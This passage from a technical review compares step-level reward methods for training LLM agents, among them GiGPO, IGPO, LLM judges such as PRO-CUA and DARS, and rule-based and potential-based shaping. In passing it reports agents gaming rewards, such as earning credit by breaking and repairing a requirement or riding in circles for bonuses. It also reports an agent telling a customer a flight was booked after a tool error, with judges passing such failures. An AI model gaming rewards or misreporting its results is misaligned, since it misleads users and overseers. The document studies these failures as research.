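| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 90.2 ± 2.3 | 75.2 ± 3.8 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points. If the ranges are standard deviations between seeds, these leads are three to four times their standard errors. They may shrink with more training, since GiGPO led by only four points in Liu and colleagues' longer WebShop runs.

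GiGPO also helped agents that see images. A 3B vision-language model trained with GiGPO solved 81.0% of small Sokoban puzzles, compared with 67.1% with GRPO. Removing either the step advantage or the whole-attempt advantage made the 1.5B text agent clearly worse, so comparisons within a state do not replace the outcome signal.

Another WebShop test combined GiGPO with two techniques from DAPO, one of which discards groups whose attempts all receive the same reward. DAPO alone raised the 1.5B model from GRPO's 56.8% to 66.1%, almost as much as GiGPO alone did. The combination reached 75.0%, so the two approaches seem to fix different problems.

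Grouping the states and computing the step advantages took 0.54 seconds per training iteration, while everything else took 363 seconds. The added time is therefore about 0.15%. Feng and colleagues report "< 0.002%", apparently because they printed a fraction as a percentage.

### Which states count as the same

GiGPO depends on states recurring, which they do in ALFWorld. Fewer than 35% of the distinct states in Feng and colleagues' runs occurred only once. The share of steps without a match is much smaller, because common states account for many steps. *GAGPO* (2026) reports that share as 7.0% after 60 training steps with GiGPO and 4.7% after 120. WebShop pages recur too, and *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports an average group of about five steps there.

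A large group isn't always informative. Early in training, many groups are large because the agent goes in circles or repeats invalid commands. Late in training, most ALFWorld groups had six to eight members, roughly one visit from each of the eight attempts. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent has learned a consistent strategy. But if all eight attempts take the same action in a state, comparing their returns can't show whether a different action would have been better.

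A developer also has to decide when two states match. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) formalises this decision as a function that GiGPO needs as input. Matching the exact text of an observation is simple, but the text may leave out something important. In ALFWorld, the message on arriving at a sink lists what is on the sink but not what the agent is carrying. Suppose the task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. One agent arrives at the sink with a clean mug and goes straight to the machine, while another arrives empty-handed and searches the cabinets. Both chose well, but matching on the message alone would give the second agent's search a negative advantage because that agent started from a worse position.

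Zhang states that comparing recorded attempts measures the effect of an action only if the agent's choice does not depend on anything outside the matched state that also affects the outcome, and each action has some chance of occurring. GiGPO's agents see their last two observations and actions, so their choices can depend on information outside the matched state.

At the other extreme, no states match. Each action is then alone in its group, so its return equals the group's average and its step advantage is zero, which reduces GiGPO to GRPO. This happens in open conversations such as those in SOTOPIA, where the partner words each reply differently, so two conversations about the same goal soon have no states in common.

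Approximate matching could help when states differ only slightly. In *PGPO* (2026), GiGPO grouped ALFWorld states whose texts were at least 90% similar and reached 88.0% and 84.8% on the two test splits. Exact matches are already common in ALFWorld, so this shows that approximate matching can work there but not that it helps GiGPO where exact matches are rare. Approximate matching could also wrongly group two shopping pages that differ only in the selected size, because their texts would be more than 90% similar even though one leads to success and the other to failure.

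*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the value of a state from the average return of steps with the same recent history. If there are too few exact matches, it adds states that have similar internal representations in the policy. A step's score is the change in estimated value from one state to the next, so a step can be scored even if the agent never tried another action in the same state.

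### Rewarding a rise in the probability of the right answer

Agents that answer questions by searching the web often reach different states because they word their queries differently. But training questions usually have known answers, and those answers can provide a score for each step. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) rewards each search for making the correct answer more probable under the agent's own policy.

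Let $y_1, \ldots, y_L$ be the tokens of the correct answer to question $q$, and $h_t$ the record of the first $t$ turns. After each turn, the training code inserts the correct answer and computes its probability per token, as a geometric mean so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage:

$$p_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_j \mid q, h_t, y_{<j})\right), \qquad r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

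Suppose an agent has to find the birth year of the architect of the Sydney Opera House. Its first search finds the architect's name and raises the probability of the right year from 0.02 to 0.10. Its second finds his biography and raises the probability to 0.85. The searches score 0.08 and 0.75. If a third search brought up a different architect and lowered the probability to 0.60, it would score −0.25.

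The last turn, in which the agent answers, gets an outcome reward based on the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. The code normalises all the rewards in a group of attempts together, then gives each turn the sum of its own reward and all later ones. A group can therefore provide a signal even if every final answer is wrong.

Wang, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to use Google search and tested them on seven sets of questions. The scores are average F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

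| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Probability gains only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both (IGPO) | 47.6 | 58.7 |

Combining the two rewards works far better than using either alone, especially for the smaller model, which more often produced groups with no differences in outcome. This is probably because the probability gains teach the agent to find evidence, while only the outcome reward applies to the turn in which it answers. The paper gives no error bars, but the combination beat both alternatives on all seven sets with both models. IGPO also scores well above GiGPO's 47.2 in the same paper, but this is weaker evidence because Wang, Dai and colleagues copied that figure from earlier work instead of running GiGPO themselves.

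The middle row shows only that training on the probability reward did not collapse in these runs, which is weaker than their conclusion that the reward is not subject to reward hacking. The agent's own reasoning is part of the record, so a lucky guess written before any search could also raise the probability and earn a reward.

The policy also changes during training, so the same search may earn a different reward later. *CIGPO* (2026) therefore measures the gain with a frozen reference model. It also uses the change in log-probability, so a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. This gives more weight to early clues.

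Both methods need a known answer that is short enough to score as text. A task such as heating a mug has no such answer, and a customer's problem may have several good solutions. For agents that talk with users, *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a turn according to how much the user's reply changes the agent's next action. The training code computes the probability of that action with the reply visible and with it hidden, then combines the difference with an outcome-based advantage. This method does not need a known answer, but a misleading reply can change the next action as much as a helpful one.

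### Using the log-ratio left by earlier training

Oh and colleagues score steps by comparing a model trained with reinforcement learning to the reference model it started from. If the trained model assigns an action a higher probability than the reference model does, training presumably favoured that action. They call the log-ratio of the two probabilities the progress advantage. It has the same form as iStar's score, but neither model has to be trained specifically to score steps.

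The derivation assumes that training maximised the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $Q^*$ be the expected future reward after an action under the best possible policy, with later penalties included. In each state, that policy has the same form as the solution in Choudhury's method:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

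The value of the state works out as $V^*(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

In the earlier shirt example with $\beta = 0.2$, this kind of training raised the probability of opening the right item from 50% to 88%. The log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, are +0.11 for the right item and −0.29 for a wrong one. Their difference is exactly 0.4, the same as the difference between the two action values, 0.8 and 0.4. The result also holds in a random environment, because $Q^*$ averages over what might happen next.

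### How far real training fits the derivation

The first difficulty is the assumption that training reaches the best possible policy, which it rarely does in practice. Oh and colleagues concede that this assumption is "barely falsifiable" for public models, whose developers seldom publish full training details.

Another problem is that the model from which reinforcement learning started was not available for most of the models tested, so Oh and colleagues used the base model from before all post-training as the reference. The log-ratio then also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning, such as a preference for a certain format. Even a perfect log-ratio measures progress towards whatever reward the developer used, which may have little to do with the agent's current task, such as buying the right shirt.

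Many training methods also have no explicit penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping, which PPO and its relatives use to limit each update, has a similar effect. Their proof assumes that every probability stays within a small factor of its value under the reference policy. But clipping limits movement from the policy that made the latest attempts, so many small updates can still carry the model far from its starting point. A policy can also stay close to the reference without being the best solution to the penalised problem.

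Oh and colleagues tested the choice of reference directly. They trained a 3B model on Sokoban and on FrozenLake, a grid game in which a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, then used the log-ratio to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles. In Sokoban, using the true reference led them to a successful attempt every time, which suggests that the score can work well after ordinary, imperfect training. When they used the base model instead, the success rate was only 4.1 points above random choice.

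In FrozenLake, all the references gave similar gains and stayed far below perfect selection. This may be partly because an advantage measures the quality of decisions but not luck. Two attempts with equally good decisions can end differently because of one random slip, so the score can't reliably identify the successful one.

### Choosing attempts, predicting success and finding mistakes

For public models, Oh and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks. On four of them, they used it to choose among eight attempts at a task. These four were WebShop, the multi-turn part of BFCLv4 (tool calls), AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) and the airline part of τ²-bench (customer service). The table gives average success rates in percent.

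| Selection method | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| WildReward-8B | 33.1 | 54.8 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect selection | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The gains came mainly from WebShop and the airline tasks. On AgentDojo, the chosen attempts succeeded less often than a single attempt in which the model always picked its most probable token (43.3% against 48.5% for Gemma, and 91.8% against 94.8% for Qwen).

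The two trained scorers in the table are fairly weak baselines because WildReward was trained on chatbot conversations and ThinkPRM on mathematics. The only comparison with a scorer trained for the task used Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM on 100 WebShop tasks, with attempts by a 7B Qwen2.5 model. The progress advantage's choices succeeded in 35 tasks, AgentPRM's in 33 and random choices in 31. The two-task difference between the scorers is too small to show that either is better.

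The main results are also somewhat optimistic, because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways to combine the log-ratio's token scores into one score per attempt and reported the best for each model and benchmark. With one fixed rule for all settings, the progress advantage still had the best average rank of the eight selection methods, but its lead was smaller, and they had chosen the fixed rule using the same results.

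The progress advantage can also be used to estimate how likely an attempt is to have succeeded. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four models, the progress advantage reached 0.78 on the airline tasks and 0.67 on τ²-bench's retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, reached 0.64 on airline and 0.82 on retail. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and for one model the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 0.96. The score also worked on other models' attempts. When Gemma4-4B and its base model were used to score attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, AUROC was 0.75.

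The fifth benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts by teams of agents, and the task is to find the step with the decisive mistake. Oh and colleagues picked the step with the lowest score. On the part of the benchmark with hand-designed agent teams, this method did nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find such mistakes.

A developer needs the weights of both models to use the progress advantage, so outside users can't apply it to most commercial models. Further training on the task can improve the score. When Oh and colleagues trained the 7B model on WebShop with GRPO and used its earlier version as the reference, the success rate of the chosen attempts rose from 35% to 38%. This variant again needs an outcome reward, but not a separate scorer.

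## Language models as judges of single steps

The step scores described so far come from the outcomes of attempts, from known answers or from a model's earlier training. A language model acting as a judge can score steps without any of these. If the request is for a red shirt in size M and the agent clicks L, the judge can mark the click as a mistake before any attempt has finished. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, places judges between fixed rules and trained reward models.

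Some judges grade a proposed action before the agent takes it, so they have only the task, the history and the current screen. Others read the finished attempt, including the result of every action and sometimes the final outcome. A judge may answer yes or no, which code turns into 1 or 0, give several scores for code to average, or mark events from which code computes a reward. Developers can also train a smaller model to reproduce a judge's answers, which makes sense when the large judge is expensive and training the agent requires many thousands of answers.

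### Grading proposed actions on a screen

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to train agents that operate websites through screenshots, clicks and typing. The judge is a general vision-language model, either Qwen3-VL-4B or GPT-5-mini, that works from a prompt, although the paper calls it a PRM.

Training runs for ten rounds, each with two stages. In the first, the current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, with up to 20 steps per task, and a program stores the states the agent reaches. In the second, the agent proposes several new actions for each stored state, the judge grades each action 1 or 0, and GRPO compares the grades of actions proposed for the same state. The agent doesn't carry out these actions, which avoids waiting for a browser.

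Every action in the group starts from the same state, so unlike GiGPO, PRO-CUA can compare actions even at a state the agent has visited only once.

The judge receives the task, the earlier actions, the proposed action and the current screenshot, on which a red mark shows where the action would land. It is prompted to predict what the action would do and then decide whether the action is correct. An action fails if it targets the wrong element, depends on something that isn't on the screen, repeats earlier work or doesn't bring the task closer to completion. It also fails if the judge can identify a strictly better alternative.

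In the shirt task, this judge should fail the choice of L at once. It should pass the step back from a wrong item, because the history shows why the agent is there. It can't predict unexpected changes on the next page, such as a message that size M has sold out. Like the human labels in mathematics, its grade marks whether a step is right and doesn't estimate $Q$.

### Comparison with a reference-action rule

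The usual alternative is a rule that compares the proposed action with a reference action from a successful attempt. He and colleagues implement it as

$$r = 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.9\, r_{\text{type}}\, r_{\text{text}}\, r_{\text{place}}.$$

Each term is 0 or 1. The format term checks that a program can parse the output. The other three check that the action has the same type as the reference action, that any typed text shares enough words with the reference text (F1 above 0.5), and that any click lands inside the same element as the reference click.

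He et al. object that this rule penalizes valid alternatives. If the reference action opens the right shirt, an agent that first filters the results by size gets only 0.1. The rule also can't use failed attempts, since they don't provide a reliable reference. Even successful attempts can mislead it. Attempt A in the shirt example succeeded despite a wrong click, so the rule would use that click as a reference and reward the agent for repeating it.

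The table compares PRO-CUA with the rule and with imitation, in which the agent learns to reproduce its own successful attempts. The figures are success rates in percent on three benchmarks of tasks on live websites.

| Agent and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 4B, imitation | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| 4B, reference rule | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
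| 4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B, untrained | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| 8B, imitation | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| 8B, reference rule | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA's clearest lead over the rule is on WebVoyager, whose websites most resemble those in the training tasks. On Mind2Web-Live, every percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 72, so the leads there are five and four tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, the rule did slightly better than PRO-CUA with the 4B agent. GPT-5 used the record and screenshots to decide whether each attempt had succeeded, so these results also depend on a model's judgment.

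The comparison mixes two differences, because PRO-CUA had better grades as well as more data. It trained on every attempt in which the agent finished and reported an answer, right or wrong, while the rule used only successful ones. He and colleagues separated the two effects by training the 4B agent on the same states from successful attempts with each kind of reward:

| Reward | WebVoyager success |
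|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 27.5 |
| Reference rule | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as judge | 36.6 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 36.8 |

With equal data, the judges led the rule by only about two points. The results have no error bars, and a two-point gap would be twice its standard error only with about 4,500 independent tasks, far more than WebVoyager contains. If the full PRO-CUA run otherwise used the same settings, the judge's better grades account for about a quarter of its 7.7-point lead, and being able to learn from failed attempts accounts for the rest. For a developer who already has plenty of successful attempts, the case for a judge is therefore much weaker than the main results suggest.

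The judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, is a small model from the same family as the agent and the same size, yet its grades raised the agent's success rate by nine points, so recognising a good click seems easier than choosing one.

### Random errors and systematic errors

He and colleagues argue that training tolerates a judge's mistakes better than best-of-N selection does, because in selection one wrong preference determines what the agent does next. Each grade in training changes the policy only slightly, and random mistakes tend to cancel over many states and candidates.

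Suppose a judge passes 80% of good actions and 40% of bad ones. When it chooses between one good and one bad candidate, breaking ties at random, it picks the bad one 30% of the time. An agent that faces ten such choices has about a 3% chance of getting them all right. Training depends instead on the gap of 0.4 between the two pass rates. With 100 grades of each kind, this gap is more than six times its standard error, so the policy reliably moves towards the good actions.

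A uniformly lenient judge also does little harm. Pass rates of 90% and 50% leave the same gap between rewards, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. In the experiment, GPT-5-mini passed about half of the proposed actions and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70%, but the trained agents performed almost equally well, which supports this part of the argument. However, He et al. did not use the same judges for best-of-N selection, so they have not measured whether training is more tolerant than selection.

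A judge used in training can be wrong quite often, as long as its mistakes don't favour one kind of bad action. Systematic errors don't cancel out. If a judge always approves of clicking the first search result, every update pushes the agent towards doing so, and the judge then scores its actions wrongly more and more often. Training can therefore also need a more reliable scorer than selection does.

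### Marks from a judge, rewards from fixed code

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a narrower role. Its method, DARS, divides a task into requirements and records which ones depend on which. After each attempt, a language model reads the whole record of the attempt once and marks where a step verified, broke or repaired a requirement. The model outputs no numbers, and fixed code turns its marks into rewards. A developer can therefore see why a step received its score and recompute the scores under another rule without calling the judge again.

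The code keeps a potential, a number that measures progress:

$$\Phi(t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i(t)\, w_i(t), \qquad w_i(t) = e^{-\lambda d_i(t)}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of requirements, and $S_i(t)$ is 1 if requirement $i$ is currently verified and 0 otherwise. If something that requirement $i$ depends on is broken, $d_i(t)$ is the number of links to the nearest broken prerequisite. Otherwise the weight $w_i(t)$ is 1. The parameter $\lambda$, usually 1, sets how quickly credit fades beyond a break. Apart from a scale factor, the reward for a step is the change in the potential, limited to the range from $-\kappa$ to $\kappa$:

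$$r_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\Phi(t) - \Phi(t-1),\, -\kappa,\, \kappa\right).$$

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four requirements, where the third depends on the first two and the fourth depends on the third. In a travel booking, these could be the date, destination, flight and seat. Suppose the agent has verified all four and then changes the date to a wrong one. The destination keeps its full credit, while the flight is one link away from the wrong date and the seat is two links away. With $\lambda = 1$, the potential changes as follows.

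| Event | Potential | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All four verified | 1 | – |
| Date broken | $(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-2})/4 \approx 0.38$ | −0.62 |
| Date repaired but not yet verified again | 0.75 | +0.37 |
| Date verified again | 1 | +0.25 |

The changes add up to zero, so breaking something and repairing it earns nothing. However, Chen and colleagues usually limit each change to $\kappa = 0.3$ in either direction. The three rewards then become −0.3, +0.3 and +0.25, so the agent gains 0.25 by making a mistake and correcting it. If it repairs and verifies the date in a single step, the rewards are −0.3 and +0.3, and the gain disappears. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this clipping removes the guarantee given by the theory of potential-based shaping.

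### Gains over GiGPO

DARS can supply step rewards for GiGPO, which otherwise has no reward until an attempt ends. In the shirt task, GiGPO alone penalised attempt D's click on the right item. Under DARS, that click gets a reward for verifying the product and its colour, even though D failed. Choosing L gets no reward, but it isn't penalised either, because the size had no earlier credit to remove. Choosing M would be rewarded, so GiGPO ranks it above L.

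The table gives success rates in percent, except in the last row, which gives the accuracy of answers found by searching.

| Task and model | GiGPO | GiGPO with DARS |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 86.9 | 96.9 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| WebShop, 7B | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Question answering, 7B | 39.5 | 41.6 |

The ten-point gain on ALFWorld is large, but it comes from one training run per method. The small error ranges that Chen and colleagues report cover only repeated tests of the finished agents. The 7B agent had almost no room to improve.

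On WebShop, DARS training started from the already trained GiGPO agents in the table, so some of the gain comes from longer training. For the 1.5B agent, extra training with GiGPO alone accounts for the whole gain. The 7B DARS agent was still 1.5 points ahead of a GiGPO agent trained for just as long. In separate 1.5B runs that used either DARS or GiGPO from the start, DARS led by five points at step 150, but GiGPO caught up by step 200. The main benefit of DARS on WebShop may be faster learning.

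In question answering, the agent eventually searched repeatedly without answering when the potential was its only reward. It beat GiGPO only when Chen and colleagues added terms that rewarded committing to an answer.

Success varied with both the dependency structure and the strength of the fading. When Chen and colleagues arranged WebShop's requirements in a single chain, in the order the agent met them, success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. In a chain, a mistake about the colour also reduces the credit for a correct price. In a separate set of ALFWorld runs, success was 90.2% with no fading, 94.3% with $\lambda = 0.5$, 91.4% with $\lambda = 1$ and 84.2% when a break removed all credit from whatever depended on it.

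All of this assumes a task whose requirements someone can list and connect. Chen and colleagues write the general structure for each kind of task by hand and leave open whether DARS would work on open-ended tasks. DARS's judge also has more information than PRO-CUA's. Its prompt includes whether the attempt succeeded and, for questions and mathematics, the correct answer.

### Training a smaller annotator

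Running a judge on thousands of attempts during training can become expensive. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to produce the same marks as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large model that they called over the internet, using 23,498 of the large model's annotations of failed attempts. On new attempts, rewards computed from the two models' marks had a correlation of 0.81. Two separate annotations by the large model had a correlation of 0.86, so the small model came close to the highest agreement it could reach.

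In two otherwise identical ALFWorld runs, the 1.5B agent peaked at 92.2% with the small annotator and 89.1% with the large one. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to noise and conclude only that the small annotator is good enough. The small annotator saved almost no time (506 seconds per training step against 512) because generating the attempts takes up most of each step. Its advantage is that the developer can run it locally instead of paying for each call.

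The large model's annotations limit how good the small model can be, because the small model learned from them. Six reviewers checked 54 of these annotations, most of them chosen because they were difficult. They found 34 correct, 12 with a minor error and 8 with a major one, such as crediting the agent for seeing an object but not for picking it up later. Chen and colleagues also had the large model annotate a sample of 1,000 failed attempts twice. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for verified requirements, 0.68 for broken ones and 0.59 for repairs. The model was least consistent about broken requirements and repairs, the events that distinguish DARS from a simple count of milestones.

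The layout of the record also affects the judge's marks. An early version listed each action's result only at the start of the next step, and the judge often credited that step instead. When Chen and colleagues placed each result beside the action that caused it, the share of ALFWorld credit given one step late fell from 39.6% to 0.7%.

### A rubric for coding agents

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to assess how a coding agent goes about fixing a bug. Hidden tests already check whether the patch works, but they don't distinguish a careful fix from a lucky one, and they give no signal when every attempt in a group fails. The judge reads the whole attempt and gives it seven scores between 0 and 1. Code then combines the scores using fixed weights.

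| Part of the rubric | Weight |
|---|---|
| The patch is small and addresses the cause | 0.15 |
| The agent's own tests reproduce the reported bug | 0.18 |
| The tests cover other cases as well | 0.12 |
| The tests make precise checks | 0.15 |
| A wrong patch would fail the tests | 0.14 |
| The agent checked that existing features still work | 0.12 |
| The agent acted on failed tests before submitting | 0.14 |

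The prompt tells the judge to deduct points when the agent ignores a failure, but not just because an error message appears, since errors are normal while an agent explores. Where an official solution exists, the judge may consult it to decide whether the agent's tests were relevant, but must not require the agent's patch to match it.

This score rates the process, but every action in an attempt shares it, so it can distinguish between two failed attempts without showing which step went wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the agent fixed 69.7% after training with the rubric. It fixed 69.1%, or three fewer bugs, after training on outcomes with a sampling method that balances successes and failures. The judge's average score rose steadily during training to 0.76, which could mean that the agent tested its work better or that it learned to get higher scores without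 testing better.

### Credit for fluent failures

Judges also make the systematic error of believing an agent's account of its own success. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of a database. In one attempt, the booking tool replied that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that it had booked the flight. A judge with a generic rubric passed the attempt with high confidence.

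The researchers tried to correct this by fitting the rubric to true outcomes. A language model revised the generic rubric after reading attempts that the judge had misjudged, together with their real results. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with outcomes on a separate set of attempts, then froze it. The final rubric requires, among other things, that the agent verify the order and complete the request without tool errors. Qwen2.5-7B was both the agent and the judge throughout.

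The test set had 62 attempts, of which 10 succeeded and 52 failed.

| Judge | Failures passed | Successes passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 72.6% |
| Generic rubric with four labelled examples | 17 of 52 | 3 of 10 | 61.3% |
| Fitted rubric | 6 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 77.4% |
| Failing every attempt | 0 of 52 | 0 of 10 | 83.9% |

The fitted rubric reduced false passes by a third, which Quinn and colleagues overstate as about half. The two rubrics disagreed on only three attempts. The fitted one was right each time, but a difference that small could easily be chance ($p = 0.248$). On WebShop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures.

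The generic judge would be nearly useless here as a source of training rewards. It passed 20% of the successes and 17% of the failures, a gap of three points, and 9 of the 11 attempts it approved had failed. Most of these wrong approvals came from the harder airline tasks, where it passed 7 of 16 failures, compared with 2 of 36 in the retail tasks. The fitted rubric widens the gap between successes and failures to about eight points, still far below the 40 in the earlier example. The judge was a 7B model from 2024, which is weak by current standards, so a stronger one would presumably do better.

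Quinn and colleagues tested verdicts on whole attempts, so these rates don't transfer directly to single steps. A step judge may be more exposed to misleading reasoning from the agent. PRO-CUA's judge is given the agent's reasoning and has to decide before any result can contradict it. He and colleagues themselves cite a benchmark, CUARewardBench, as evidence that even proprietary models are still poor at judging single steps of computer use.

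DARS had a similar problem with its first ALFWorld prompt, which led the judge to give full or nearly full credit to 6 of 51 failed attempts. Chen and colleagues then required the judge to check that the agent was handling the right object and had put it in the right place, and to count the objects when a task required more than one. After that, only one failed attempt received such credit, and the average credit for successful attempts barely changed.

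## Dense rewards computed by rules

Fixed code gives the same score no matter how confidently an agent describes its work. A rule that deducts a point whenever a tool returns an error would have penalized the failed flight booking that the judge missed. But someone has to decide in advance what the code should check.

### What the code checks

Most step rules check one of five things.

| What the code checks | Example in the shirt task | What it can miss |
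|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference action | The agent clicks the same item as in a recorded success | Other good actions |
| A well-formed and correct tool call | The purchase names a real product and a valid size | Whether the call made sense at that point |
| A subgoal reached | The right item's page is open | Good routes that skip the subgoal |
| The share of tests passed | The item and colour in the cart are right, the size is wrong | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
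| A forbidden action | The agent buys before choosing a size | Whether the permitted actions help |

On graphical interfaces, code can check whether a click landed inside the right element, whether the page address changed or what a form contains. Hu and colleagues consider such evidence easier to audit than preference labels but do not assume it is complete or impossible to game. PRO-CUA points out that reference matching also penalises valid alternatives.

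The simplest rules for tool calls check only their form. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) deducts 0.1 for an invalid tool call and another 0.1 if the first turn contains no call. These checks only compare strings, so they add almost no computation.

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed scale for airline customer service. Each τ-bench task comes with a list of correct tool calls. Their code gave 1 point for an exact match, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for a call that only looked something up and 0.1 for any other change to the database. It subtracted 0.1 for an error and 0.2 for a repeated call. They trained two models with a version of GRPO that also compares attempts turn by turn. The table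 gives success rates in percent on 50 new tasks with four attempts each.

| Training reward | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 63.8 | 58.0 |
| Outcome only | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Outcome and first set of step rewards | 57.3 | 54.0 |
| Outcome and recalibrated step rewards | 66.7 | 69.5 |

Training with the first set of step rewards made both models worse. To find out why, Modecrua and colleagues compared the successful and failed attempts among 5,952 recorded ones. Lookups were about equally common in both (50.1% and 50.0%), so rewarding them did not help distinguish success from failure. About a quarter of the training signal went to lookups and unlisted database changes, compared with none under the outcome reward. The recalibrated scale gives no reward for a lookup and deducts 0.1 for an unlisted change. A more careful comparison of the calls' arguments also removed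 23.5% of false matches.

The reward scale explains only part of the damage, however. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap between the 30B model's first step rewards and the outcome reward to a lower learning rate, which leaves about four points for the rewards themselves. Another outcome-only run, with ordinary GRPO, also ended at 54.0%. The study is good evidence that careless step rewards are risky, but its evidence that careful ones help is weak, because the recalibrated rewards beat the outcome reward by 1.5 points on the 30B model, or three attempts out of 200, which could easily be chance.

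Subgoal rewards did much better in *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), where an agent had to finish every stage of a chain of file operations to succeed. Code gave credit when a call met a pending requirement, such as testing a change before submitting it, and a penalty when a call broke a rule, such as overwriting a file that the agent had never read. In one comparison with a 4B model, the final success rate was 34% with these rewards and 1% with the outcome reward alone. The share of training updates in which every attempt failed with the same reward fell from 65% to 8%. DAPO, which keeps sampling until it finds groups of attempts with differing rewards, reduced that share only to 54% and generated 5.6 times as many attempts. In other runs on these tasks, the outcome-only agent caught up by the end of training, so the added rewards only made learning faster.

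### Potential-based shaping

A bonus for progress can teach an agent to make the same progress over and over. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the start. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on reward shaping, gives a simpler example in which an agent moves along a row of positions. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

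Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. A programmer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, like the one in DARS, and adds its change to the ordinary reward:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each position, with no discount. A move back now loses the 3 points that a move forward earned, so the round trip scores −2 points, as it did without any bonus.

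The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. If the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_{T+1}$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If every final state has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes the expected total of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy unless the environment meets further conditions.

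Suppose the potential in the shirt task is half a point for having the right item open and another half for having the right size selected. Buying anything ends the attempt and returns the potential to zero.

| Attempt | Shaping reward for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| B (success) | search 0; open right item +0.5; choose M +0.5; buy −1 | 0 |
| C (failure) | search 0; open wrong item 0; buy 0 | 0 |
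| D (failure) | search 0; open right item +0.5; choose L 0; buy −0.5 | 0 |

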